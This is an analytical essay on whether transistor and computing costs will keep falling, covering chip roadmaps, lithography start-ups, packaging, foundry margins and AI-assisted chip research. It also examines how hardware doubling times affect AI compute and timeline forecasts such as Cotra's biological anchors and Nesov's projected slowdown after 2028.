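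Computing has kept getting cheaper even though transistor costs are flat. TSMC makes the H100 and the GB300 on versions of the same process, yet the GB300 has 2.6 times as many transistors for 1.6 times the H100's 2025 price. Its somewhat higher density explains part of this, but Nvidia also chose to charge less for each square millimetre of chip. The rest of the GB300's advantage in Epoch AI's measure comes from its faster 4-bit arithmetic.

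A rise in Nvidia's margin can also hide technical progress. Suppose its gross margin rose from 60% of the price to 75% between the P100 and the GB300 (both numbers are invented). The ratio of price to production cost would have gone from 2.5 to 4, so performance per dollar of production cost would have risen 59-fold, compared with 37-fold per dollar of price. Competition could later push the margin back down and make computing cheaper for a few years without any better technology.

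Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centres, and the cost of these chips suggests how far prices could fall if chip designers took smaller margins. Epoch AI counts what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which includes no margin like Nvidia's. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, though an outside customer would have to pay more for it. The upward trend does not depend on Google's and Amazon's chips, since performance per dollar for Nvidia's main chips alone grew by 46% a year between the first and last quarters of the series.

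Many AI developers rent their chips by the hour, so the 49% figure is a poor guide to what they paid in 2026. Epoch AI uses purchase prices, and its series stops at the end of 2025. Rents also depend on how scarce chips are. In a shortage, they can rise even for old models, while each new generation still offers more performance for its purchase price.

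## Could transistor costs start halving every two years again?

Under chipmakers' published plans, transistor costs will not start halving every two years again. TSMC's next full node will raise density by about 20%, some two and a half years after the last one, so a wafer would have to cost half as much to match that pace. Reported wafer prices are rising. Several start-ups promise much cheaper wafers, but switching to them would cut costs only once, and the old pace would require a similar cut every two years.

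### What each node would have to deliver

If the cost of a transistor halves every two years, then after T years it stands at 0.5^(T/2) of its old value. Combining this with the cost identity, and assuming that yields stay the same, gives

new wafer cost / old wafer cost = density gain × 0.5^(T/2)

If a new node arrives every 2.5 years, the cost of a transistor must fall to 0.42 of its previous value at each node to halve every two years. With a density gain of only 1.2-fold per node, the price of a wafer would have to halve each time (1.2 × 0.42 = 0.50). If wafer prices stayed the same, density would have to rise 2.4-fold at each node.

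Both inputs are close to TSMC's schedule. In 2025 TSMC expected its 2 nm node, N2, to enter volume production late that year. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that its 1.4 nm node, A14, would follow in 2028 with a gain in chip density of "close to 20%". Wei called A14 a full-node step, a term that used to mean a doubling of density. To match the old pace, wafer costs would have to fall by 45% if A14 arrives at the start of 2028, or by 58% if it arrives at the end of the year.

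The rest of the roadmap is no faster. These figures come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026):

| Node | Volume production | Gain in density | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | 2027 | 7–10% | N2P, an improved N2 |
| A14 | 2028 | 20% | N2 |
| A13 | 2029 | 6% | A14 |
| A12 | 2029 | not disclosed | A16 |

A13 is A14 with every length reduced by about 3%. From N2 to A13, density rises by 27% in about three and a half years. At that rate, the cost of a transistor would take about ten years to halve, even if TSMC never raised its prices again. A16 and A12 are for data-centre chips and supply power from the back of the wafer. Tom's Hardware expects A12 to improve on A16 about as much as A14 does on N2, which would make the gain for those chips about 30% by 2029.

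TSMC's figure for chip density assumes a chip that is half logic, 30% memory and 20% analog circuits. Logic becomes 23% denser at A14, so memory and analog circuits together must become around 15% denser for the whole chip to be close to 20% denser. This is encouraging because memory did not shrink at all at 3 nm.

The interval between nodes looks similar further ahead. Imec expects 0.3 nm nodes by 2038 (Shilov, 2026, *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*). If the steps after 1.4 nm are 1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 nm, that is four nodes in ten years, or one every two and a half years.

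### What the companies expect

Intel used to be the most optimistic of the large chip companies. In October 2021 Pat Gelsinger, then its chief executive, predicted that Intel would match or beat Moore's law for the next decade. Two years later, in a talk at MIT, he said the number of transistors on a chip was doubling closer to every three years. The cost per transistor was improving even more slowly. In the same talk he said that a modern factory cost about $20 billion, twice as much as seven or eight years earlier.

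Jensen Huang of Nvidia had gone further in September 2022, when he was asked about the high prices of Nvidia's new graphics cards. He said that Moore's law was dead and that nobody should expect chips to get cheaper. Huang was defending a price increase, so his answer is weak evidence. Gelsinger's statement is stronger evidence because Intel was trying to convince investors and foundry customers that it could return to the old pace.

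TSMC promises better chips but avoids promising cheaper transistors. Kevin Zhang, a senior executive there, said in 2024 that he didn't care whether Moore's law was alive or dead as long as the technology kept improving. TSMC's customers give it little reason to care. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 66% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and silicon accounts for only a few per cent of an AI chip's price. Buyers of these chips will pay more per transistor for lower power consumption. Tom's Hardware says that costs matter less for TSMC's A16 and A12 nodes than for the nodes it designs for phones.

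Lip-Bu Tan, who took over Intel in 2025, has been more cautious than Gelsinger. That July he told employees that there would be "no more blank checks" and that investment in 14A, Intel's next node, would depend on confirmed orders. Intel warned in its filings that it might drop 14A if it could not find a large outside customer.

Unlike chipmakers, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey has no need to sell factory capacity. He and colleagues at MIT have compiled a database of processors up to 2025. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) concludes that transistor counts are definitely growing more slowly than Moore's law would predict. He sees room for better software and smaller switches, but thinks companies will have to change how they organise themselves and do business to exploit it.

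### Intel's five nodes in four years

Intel has tried to regain the old pace. After its long delay at 10 nm, it announced in July 2021 that it would go through five nodes in four years:

| Node | Planned readiness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 7 | 2021 | Processors on sale in late 2021 |
| Intel 4 | Late 2022 | Processors on sale in December 2023 |
| Intel 3 | Late 2023 | Processors on sale in June 2024 |
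| 20A | 2024 | Cancelled for products in September 2024 |
| 18A | Early 2025 | Processors on sale in January 2026 |

The delays are smaller than they look, because the plan's dates refer to when a process was ready for manufacturing, and products normally follow some months later. But of the five nodes, Intel introduced only two new generations, Intel 4 and 18A. Intel 7 was a new name for an improved version of the 10 nm process, Intel 3 was a refinement of Intel 4, and no product used 20A.

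Intel said that logic was twice as dense on Intel 4 as on Intel 7, and that 18A was up to 30% denser than Intel 3. Leaving out the small gain from Intel 4 to Intel 3, these figures imply that density rose 2.6-fold in a little over four years. That is a doubling about every three years, the pace Gelsinger had conceded at MIT. Intel was also catching up with TSMC, and a company that is behind can use tools and methods others have already proved.

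The effect on cost is harder for outsiders to judge. Intel's foundry division lost $7 billion in 2023 and more than $13 billion in 2024, but part of that loss came from running factories below capacity. In October 2025 Intel's finance chief said that 18A yields were high enough to supply customers but too low to earn a proper margin. A company can therefore meet most of its schedule for new nodes while its transistors remain expensive.

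### One saving or many

Most proposals for cheaper transistors would lower the cost once, so it helps to convert a saving into years of the old trend:

years of the old trend = 2 × log₂(old cost / new cost)

Halving the cost of a wafer would cut the cost of a transistor by as much as two years of the old trend did. A tenfold reduction, the largest anyone has promised, would match 6.6 years of that trend. After that, the cost of a transistor would go back to falling at whatever rate density and wafer prices allowed. Keeping to the old trend for 20 years would take a reduction of about 1,000-fold.

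### New ways to print a wafer

The best-known proposals target lithography, so its share of the cost limits how much they can save. If lithography makes up 35% of processing cost, as in the 1992 roadmap, making it free would make a wafer 35% cheaper. Under the old trend, transistor costs fell by that much every 1.2 years. The true limit is somewhat higher, because a machine that prints a layer in one pass also saves the etching and coating between passes.

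High-NA EUV machines can print lines about 40% closer together than standard EUV machines can. If everything on a chip shrank as much, density would rise 2.8-fold. But TSMC plans to use standard machines for its A14, A13 and A12 manufacturing processes, and density will rise slowly anyway. This suggests that wires, memory and the transistors themselves now limit density more than printing does.

Zhang told Tom's Hardware in April 2026 that High-NA was "very, very expensive" and that TSMC's engineers kept finding ways to do without it. In October, Wei said that TSMC would adopt it in 2030, when he expects the technology to be mature and its cost low enough for mass production (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). TSMC wants to introduce larger masks a year later. A High-NA machine exposes only half as much area at a time as a standard one, so the largest chips need two exposures joined together. Larger masks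 would remove this drawback and let the machines print more wafers an hour.

The American start-up xLight wants to replace the light source in EUV machines. Today a laser vaporises tiny droplets of tin to produce the light, which wastes most of the energy. xLight would use a particle accelerator that could supply up to 20 machines. Gelsinger became its executive chairman after leaving Intel, and in December 2025 the US government provisionally agreed to invest up to $150 million in the company. xLight has said that its source would roughly halve the cost of printing a wafer. If that is right, and printing makes up 35% of the wafer's total cost, the wafer would become 17.5% cheaper, a saving that took about seven months under the old trend. The company was aiming for a prototype by 2028, so these savings are still projections.

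Substrate, another American start-up, makes the largest claim. It is developing lithography with X-rays, also produced by an accelerator, and plans to run its own factories. When it announced its plans in October 2025, it said that a leading-edge wafer was on course to cost $100,000 by the end of the decade and that it could produce one for about $10,000. Most of a wafer's cost lies outside lithography, so Substrate would also have to make the rest of the process far cheaper to achieve a tenfold reduction.

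The factor of ten also depends on a forecast. Compared with the higher reported price of a 2 nm wafer today, $30,000, a price of $10,000 would be a threefold reduction, equal to 3.2 years of progress if costs halved every two years. If Substrate reaches that price by 2030, with transistors as dense as TSMC's will be at A14 and every chip working, a billion transistors would cost $0.69, compared with $2.06 on the 5 nm node of 2020. The cost would have halved every 6.3 years over the decade, slower than Intel's average before 2014.

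Substrate's evidence so far is mainly published images of printed patterns, with details about 12 nm across, comparable to what High-NA machines can print. A production machine also has to align dozens of layers to within a few nanometres and process well over 100 wafers an hour, and the images don't show that Substrate's machine can do either. IBM spent years on X-ray lithography in the 1980s and 1990s without bringing it into mass production.

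### Stacking transistors

Stacking transistors reduces the second term of the cost identity, the silicon area per transistor. Logic circuits use two complementary kinds of transistor, which normally sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, puts one on top of the other. According to Shilov, imec expects CFETs to become viable at the 0.7 nm node, which would arrive around 2033 if nodes keep coming every two and a half years.

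A CFET can at best halve the area of a circuit. On TSMC's standard mix, halving only the logic would shrink the chip to 75% of its old size and raise density by a third. Halving the memory as well would shrink the chip to 60% and raise density by two thirds. Both gains fall short of the 2.4-fold increase that the old pace requires, even before counting the extra manufacturing steps. With the larger gain and a wafer that cost 20% more (an invented figure), a transistor would become 28% cheaper, which is about one year's progress at the old pace.

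In June 2026 IBM unveiled a prototype chip that doubles transistor density using what it calls a nanostack architecture. A prototype shows that a structure can work but gives little idea of its yield or cost. The CFET circuits that Wong and colleagues describe contain about 1,000 transistors, while a GB300 has 208 billion.

Chipmakers could in principle go on adding layers and so get a repeated saving. Whether they do depends on how much each layer costs. Let B be the cost of the steps that all the layers share, c the extra cost of each layer, and L the number of layers. Then

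cost per transistor ∝ (B + L × c) / L = B/L + c

Adding layers divides the shared cost among more transistors, but the cost per transistor never falls below c. Flash memory has become cheaper this way because its makers etch holes through many layers at once, which keeps c small. Logic is much less regular, so engineers would have to print and wire most layers separately. They would also have to build each new layer without overheating the ones below, and remove heat from the finished chip.

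Channels made of materials only a few atoms thick, such as molybdenum disulphide, could reduce current leakage. The gate can control a very thin channel more easily, so transistors could have shorter gates. In 2025 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a working molybdenum disulphide processor with 5,900 transistors, more than twice as many as Intel's first processor had in 1971. Making good electrical contact with such thin layers across a whole wafer remains difficult, and the cost of manufacturing with any of these materials is unknown.

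### Several chips in one package

Joining chips in one package is the surest way to keep transistor counts rising. TSMC (2026) now produces packages with 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once. It plans to reach 14 times the exposure area in 2028, enough for about ten large processors and 20 stacks of memory. In 2029, it plans to reach 40 times the exposure area with a different technology.

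Going from 5.5 to 14 in two years is equivalent to doubling every year and a half. A chart of transistors per package could therefore show growth faster than Moore's law while the cost of each transistor stayed the same. The buyer gets more transistors because the package contains more silicon, and pays for all of it. Gelsinger's forecast of a trillion transistors in one package by 2030 was a prediction about size, not about the cost of each transistor.

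Packaging several small chips together does save some money, because a larger share of small chips work. In the earlier example, a billion transistors at 5 nm cost $6.30 on a large AI chip and $3.30 on a smaller one. Replacing the large chip with several small ones would therefore nearly halve the cost, which would take 1.9 years if costs halved every two years. Designers who sell large chips with faulty parts switched off have already made some of that saving, though, and the package adds its own cost and can fail.

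### More competition

Competition could lower the price of a transistor without any new technology. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, so every $100 of wafers it sold cost an average of $33.60 to make. If a rival forced the margin down to 50%, the price of those wafers would fall to $67, a drop that took 1.1 years when transistor costs halved every two years. Selling them at cost would match 3.1 years of that trend, but it would leave TSMC no money for research or new factories.

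TSMC has less room to cut prices on its newest nodes, because they earn lower margins at first. It told investors that starting 2 nm production would reduce its overall margin by three to four percentage points in the second half of 2026. Prices could also rise. Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% margin. At that margin, a wafer that cost $33.60 to make would sell for $240. He said that TSMC would not suddenly raise prices fourfold or fivefold, because its customers could not survive it.

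New competitors will take years to have much effect. Asked about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan for a large chip factory, Wei told investors that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production, according to SemiWiki. By October 2026 TSMC was in talks about using Terafab's capacity, and Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any factory they shared. If the talks succeed, Terafab, the most ambitious newcomer, will add to TSMC's output instead of competing with it.

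Competition among several foundries could also speed up technical progress, as it probably did in the 1990s. This could have a longer-lasting effect than a cut in margins, but only if the rivals can afford to keep up. Samsung has large profits from memory and Intel has support from the US government, so TSMC may face stronger competition at A14 than it did at 3 nm.

### Could AI speed up chip research?

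All of these proposals assume that people do the research. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argues that AI could take over this work, which would speed up progress. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which AI designs better chips, the chips run more and better AI, and that AI does more chip research.

Whether the loop accelerates depends on r, the number of times chip technology doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If r is above 1, the supply of AI researchers grows faster than research gets harder, so each doubling of the technology takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

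In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) start from an estimate of about 5 for computing per dollar. They reduce it to 3 because thinking makes up perhaps 60% of the inputs to hardware research, then double it to 6 because more computing also makes each AI more capable. They lower it to 4 because the easiest discoveries come first, then somewhat further because the technology is approaching its limits. They put the chance that this loop alone would produce acceleration at very roughly 65%, ignoring regulation and other human obstacles.

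The starting figure is plausible. Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistor counts grew by 35% a year while the number of researchers grew by about 7%, which makes r, the ratio of the two, 5. But for a large buyer like Nvidia, the cost of a transistor has halved only every 12 to 22 years since the 28 nm node, so transistors per dollar have grown by only 3 to 6% a year. If research effort kept growing by 7%, r for transistors per dollar is between 0.5 and 0.9. Davidson and colleagues' first two adjustments raise that to between 0.6 and 1.0, and their other adjustments would lower it.

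This estimate is rough, because prices include foundries' margins, and research budgets may have grown at a different rate. It doesn't refute Davidson and colleagues' argument, because their loop depends on computing per dollar, which still doubles about every two years for AI. But it means AI could improve chips a lot through better design without making transistors much cheaper. If r is between 0.5 and 0.9, total research effort would have to grow by roughly 50 to 110% a year to restore the old pace. A human workforce couldn't grow that fast for long, but a population of AI researchers might.

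### Experiments, factories and early results

More thinking helps only if experiments can keep up. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that hardware researchers have to test ideas in the physical world, and that much of their knowledge passes from master to apprentice without being written down. A leading-edge wafer spends about three months or more in the factory, so engineers who need the result of one full run before starting the next can complete about four a year. If waiting for results takes up 40% of a research project's time and AI makes the rest instantaneous, the project finishes 2.5 times as fast, by the same reasoning as Amdahl's law.

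Faster research would also have less effect than in the 1990s, when each node doubled density. Suppose that AI let TSMC introduce a node every year, each 20% denser than the last. If wafer prices stayed constant, the cost of a transistor would still take 3.8 years to halve, so AI would have to find larger improvements too. Wafer prices would probably rise, because TSMC writes off its equipment over five years and would have to replace or convert some of it much sooner.

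Davidson and colleagues expect it to take months to bring a new technology into existing factories, many more months to print enough chips, and years to build new factories. They think AI could shorten these delays. In July 2026 TSMC said that developing a technology such as A14, which is due in 2028, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years, and that there are no shortcuts. This is poor evidence about how much AI could speed up the process, because work on A14 began before today's AI tools existed.

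AI already helps with chip design. Nvidia's Bill Dally said in 2022 that an AI program could adapt the company's library of basic circuits to a new node in a few days, work that had taken ten people most of a year. In 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, had found a simplification in an arithmetic circuit for one of its AI chips. These tools reduce the fixed cost of designing a chip. For illustration, suppose design accounted for half of what a customer spent on a low-volume chip. Halving the design cost would then make each transistor 25% cheaper. The same saving would make little difference for a chip that sells in the millions.

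Gains in manufacturing look smaller. Wei said in 2024 that TSMC was using AI in its factories and that each 1% gain in productivity was worth about $1 billion to the company. But making a wafer 1% cheaper lowers the cost of a transistor only as much as the old trend did in about ten days. In 2026 TSMC credited part of its high margin to productivity and cost improvements, but did not say how much came from AI. The company is keeping such savings as profit while demand exceeds supply, so they would not appear in transistor prices yet.

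### Physical limits

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that transistors will probably stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nm, a few atoms across. This is an actual length, unlike the figure in the name of imec's 0.7 nm node, where neighbouring transistors will still be tens of nanometres apart.

Energy sets another limit. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, estimates that the current kind of chip could become another 50 to 1,000 times more energy efficient. At one doubling every two years, that would take 11 to 20 years. Davidson and colleagues put the possible improvement at 100-fold for the current technology and about a million-fold if chips approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information (about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature). Chips that avoid erasing information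 could in theory use less. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* adds that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches these limits.

These limits on size and energy don't set a minimum cost. Even if transistors never shrank again, they could become cheaper if wafers cost less to process. A blank 300 mm wafer costs about $100 to $200, and a finished one at 2 nm sells for more than $20,000. Nearly all of the difference pays for the thousand or more processing steps, the machines and the foundry's profit. Those costs could fall a long way before reaching any physical limit, but for two decades each new node has required more steps and more expensive machines.

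## How much does the doubling time matter for AI forecasts?

Over the next few years it matters little whether computing per dollar doubles every two years or every four, because AI companies are raising their spending much faster than chips improve. It matters a great deal over several decades, especially if spending stops growing.

### Spending times performance per dollar

Many AI forecasts start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train one model. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The basic calculation is

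training compute = money spent on the training run × operations per dollar

Operations per dollar depend on a chip's speed, price and working life. Nesov (2025) estimates in *Slowdown After 2028* that a Blackwell chip costs about $55,000, including its share of the server, network and building. Its peak speed is 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If programs reach 40% of that peak and the chip runs for four years (an assumed lifetime), it performs about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, or 2.3 × 10¹⁸ per dollar, excluding the cost of electricity.

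Forecasters usually consider investment, hardware price-performance and algorithmic progress, because better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, for example, combines the first two into "physical FLOP" and then adjusts the total for algorithmic progress.

In November 2026 Epoch AI put the growth of training compute for leading language models at 5-fold a year and the growth of training costs at 3.5-fold. Performance per dollar was growing 1.49-fold. Because these rates multiply, their logarithms add, so hardware's share of the growth is

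ln 1.49 / ln 5 = 0.40 / 1.61 = 0.25

Better hardware accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute, and higher spending accounts for nearly all the rest. After ten years, a dollar buys 59 times as much computing if the doubling time is 1.7 years, and 6 times as much if it is four years. Spending that grows 3.5-fold a year makes up for that tenfold difference in 22 months.

| Doubling time of computing per dollar | Growth in training compute per year, if spending grows 3.5-fold | Years to a 1,000-fold increase | Years to a 1,000-fold increase if spending is flat |
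|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 5.3-fold | 4.2 | 17 |
| 2 years | 4.9-fold | 4.3 | 20 |
| 3 years | 4.4-fold | 4.7 | 30 |
| 4 years | 4.2-fold | 4.8 | 40 |

If spending keeps growing, the slowest rate in the table delays a 1,000-fold increase by about eight months compared with the fastest. If spending stays flat, the delay is 23 years.

### What the records showed by 2017

Early forecasters often assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper at its usual rate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, checked what that rate was. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four long-run records, and AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) adds two for recent graphics chips:

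| Measure of computing per dollar | Period | Years to a tenfold gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions per second | Since the 1940s | 5–5.6 | 1.5–1.7 years |
| Floating-point operations per second | Since the 1940s | 7.7 | 2.3 years |
| Several measures | About 1990–2015 | 4 | 1.2 years |
| Peak 32-bit speed of graphics chips | About 2011–2017 | 10–16 | 3.0–4.8 years |
| PassMark score of graphics chips | To early 2017 | 12 | 3.7 years |

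The recent rate was about a third of the rate over the previous 25 years. Grace (2017), who worked on the study, called the slowdown tentative because the price and performance figures were "a real mess". Errors in such figures can obscure a six-year trend even when they hardly affect a 70-year one.

In the nine years after 2016, computing per dollar would have risen 178-fold at the old pace of a tenfold gain every four years, and 5.6-fold at the slower pace of a tenfold gain every 12 years. Between Nvidia's P100 and GB300, it actually rose 37-fold for the arithmetic that AI uses, but only 1.6-fold for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. AI Impacts was therefore right that the old pace had ended, but its 32-bit data could not show how much AI would gain from matrix units and shorter numbers. The comparison is imperfect because AI Impacts tracked the cheapest graphics chips, while the P100 and GB300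 are expensive data-centre models.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated the compute it would need from biological quantities, such as the amount of computation a human brain performs. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, summarised the other inputs in a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*:

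| Input | Rate of change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | About 2 million-fold by 2100 |
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubles about every 2 years until 2040 | 1% of the GDP of the largest economy |
| Compute needed for a given result | Halves every 2–3 years | 10-fold to 100,000-fold |

With these inputs, the median date was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

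Cotra's hardware forecast did not require transistors to get much cheaper. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists three factors that could together raise computing per dollar about 144-fold in 20 years, which is a doubling every 2.8 years. Better transistors contribute a factor of 3, chip designs suited to AI contribute 6, and lower costs and prices contribute 8 once designs stop changing so fast. A threefold gain in 20 years is a doubling every 12.6 years. That is close to the fast end of the range for Nvidia, whose cost per transistor has taken 12 to 22 years to halve since the 28 nm node.

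Many of these gains can happen only once, which weakens the forecast. Part of the factor of 6 came from replacing 16-bit numbers with 8-bit ones, which doubled speed, and Nvidia has already moved to 4-bit numbers. Cotra had not interviewed any hardware experts and described the hardware forecasts as the ones "most likely to be knowably mistaken".

A forecasting tournament in 2022 provided a test of how much they mattered. It included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put their median answers into Cotra's model. The last column shows how far apart the two assumptions drift by 2050, leaving out any limits:

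| Input from 2025 onwards | Cotra | Superforecasters | Gap after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time of the price of computing | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 15-fold |
| Doubling time of spending on the largest run | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 130-fold |

The chance that someone could afford the necessary compute by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar found that spending was the biggest cause of the difference, followed by the price of computing.

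The superforecasters soon proved too pessimistic. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but by Epoch AI's estimates, the cost had passed that figure by 2023. They also expected a dollar to buy 7 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2024. The Blackwell estimate of 2.3 × 10¹⁸ is closer to Cotra's updated forecast for 2025, which was 3.8 × 10¹⁸. Part of the gap between the forecasts arose because the tournament asked about retail prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get.

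Cotra's largest error was about algorithms, not hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra came fairly close on spending and computing per dollar but expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, when they improved by 200%. Over five years, that error compounds to a factor of 65, while the difference between a hardware doubling time of 1.7 years and one of four years amounts to a factor of 3.2.

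The effect of the doubling time is small compared with the uncertainty about how much compute transformative AI needs. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra's estimates of this covered more than 20 orders of magnitude. If the requirement is near the low end, transformative AI could arrive soon even if hardware progresses as slowly as the superforecasters predicted.

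### If spending stops growing around 2028

Nesov argues that hardware will become the main constraint once companies can no longer raise their spending. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. A data centre in Abilene, Texas, planned for 2026 with 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips, would be about 160 times as fast as that system. Over those four years, computing power for training was therefore growing 3.55-fold a year, while the cost of the largest system grew 2.35-fold a year.

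At that rate the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the first sum barely plausible and the second out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending levels off, training compute can grow only as fast as computing per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. Training compute would have grown 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

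That date depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Years to another 2,000-fold increase | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 19 | 2047 |
| 2 years | 22 | 2050 |
| 3 years | 33 | 2061 |
| 4 years | 44 | 2072 |

One reader objected that Nvidia's profit margins would collapse if demand stopped growing, which would make computing cheaper. Nesov replied that removing the margin would cut the cost of a training system by 60% at most, equivalent to only 2.8 years of progress at 1.4-fold a year. The same reader also estimated growth from the supply of silicon instead of its price. If chip production grows 1.3-fold a year and performance per square millimetre 1.2-fold, compute grows 1.56-fold a year, and the 2,000-fold increase arrives around 2045. This assumes that someone pays for the extra chips, so spending could not have completely stopped growing.

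Companies had not reached the limit by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. At that rate of growth, it would be spending about $640 billion a year by late 2028, so the growth has to slow within a few years unless revenue grows about as fast.

Nesov's estimate for 2026 was also close. The Abilene system would have been equivalent to about 1.1 million H100 chips, and the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has the equivalent of 1.5 million. But Nesov's trend requires about 15 million by 2028, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have 3.7 million in January of that year. Unless companies train a single model across several sites or build something much larger, growth will slow even before funding runs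 out.

Construction time is one reason. At 5-fold growth a year, training compute rises tenfold in 17 months, but a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says that a major upgrade to a chip factory also takes about two years. Companies can start the next site before finishing the current one, but they must then commit money before they know whether the previous increase in compute was worthwhile.

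Another reason is that the largest training runs are growing faster than the supply of chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, so if the largest training run grows 5-fold a year, it needs twice as large a share of new chips every year. If it began with 5% of them (an invented figure), it would need all of them in a little over four years.

A slowdown around 2028 is therefore plausible at any of the doubling times in the table. The doubling time determines how fast compute grows afterwards. One reader of *Slowdown After 2028* suggested that AI progress might not slow visibly until 2031 or 2032, because researchers need time to learn how to use the compute they already have.

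### Would chips keep improving on a flat budget?

Some people doubt that computing per dollar would keep improving if spending stopped growing. Chipmakers pay for research out of revenue, and past progress took more and more researchers. If revenue stayed flat, they argue, research budgets would stop growing and progress would slow to almost nothing.

Earlier estimates make it possible to check this. Research effort on chips has grown about 7% a year, and Davidson and colleagues started from an estimate that computing per dollar doubles r = 5 times whenever total research effort to date doubles. After a long period of 7% growth, each year's research adds about 7% to that total. If the budget then stays flat, every later year adds the same amount, so

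doublings after t years = r × log₂(1 + 0.07 × t)

After 20 years, this gives 6.3 doublings, or an 80-fold gain, compared with about ten doublings if budgets had kept growing. The doubling time is initially two years, but lengthens to 3.4 years after ten years and almost five years after twenty.

The doubters are closer to the truth about transistors. Recent prices imply an r of only 0.5 to 0.9 for transistors per dollar, so after 20 years of flat budgets, a dollar would buy only 1.5 to 2.2 times as many transistors. The larger gain in computing per dollar would have to come from better chip designs, and the r for computing per dollar may not stay at 5 once designers have used up the one-time savings.

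The rising cost of factories is another reason for doubt. A reader of *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* noted that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes around 25 years to double. At those rates, starting from a $17 billion TSMC factory in 2020, a single factory would cost the world's annual output by about 2080. Growth in factory costs has to slow long before then, and it may already have done so. Doubling every four years would put a comparable factory at $48 billion in 2026, about twice the cost of TSMC's planned project in Texas.

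### Has progress been speeding up since 1900?

Others think the usual estimates of growth are too low. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a post from 2023, extends a well-known chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that begins with mechanical calculators in 1900. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's chart curves upwards. In the post's fitted curve, the doubling time was 0.93 years in 2023 and keeps getting shorter. The curve projects roughly 1,000 times as much computing per dollar by 2030, compared with about ten times from an ordinary exponential trend.

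The argument is that each technology, such as the vacuum tube or the graphics chip, improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. A trend fitted to one technology therefore misses the jump to the next. This happened in 2017, when AI Impacts' record of 32-bit arithmetic showed none of the gains from matrix units.

But over the long record, growth in computing per dollar accelerated sharply once, around 1940, rather than continuously. Before then, according to one data set that AI Impacts examined, computing per dollar took about 20 years to rise tenfold. The economist William Nordhaus found that it fell. Growth since 1940 has averaged about 55% a year, but it was below 30% in the 1960s and 1970s, around 80% in the 1980s and 1990s, and slower again after 2010. A curve fitted to the whole period since 1900 bends upwards largely because it starts with four decades of very little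 progress.

A former chip designer who replied to the post found that recent growth in computing per dollar had been slowing rather than accelerating. The first 100-fold gain after 1997 took six years, the next took nine, and the third took 11. The doubling time had therefore lengthened from 0.9 years to 1.7.

Purchases of AI chips since then also count against the forecast. From early 2023 to late 2025, the computing that buyers got per dollar rose about 2.5-fold, whereas a doubling every 0.93 years would have raised it nearly eightfold. Reaching a 1,000-fold gain by 2030 would now require a further 400-fold improvement in about five years. A new technology could in principle provide it, but no chipmaker has announced one that would.

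### The falling cost of a given capability

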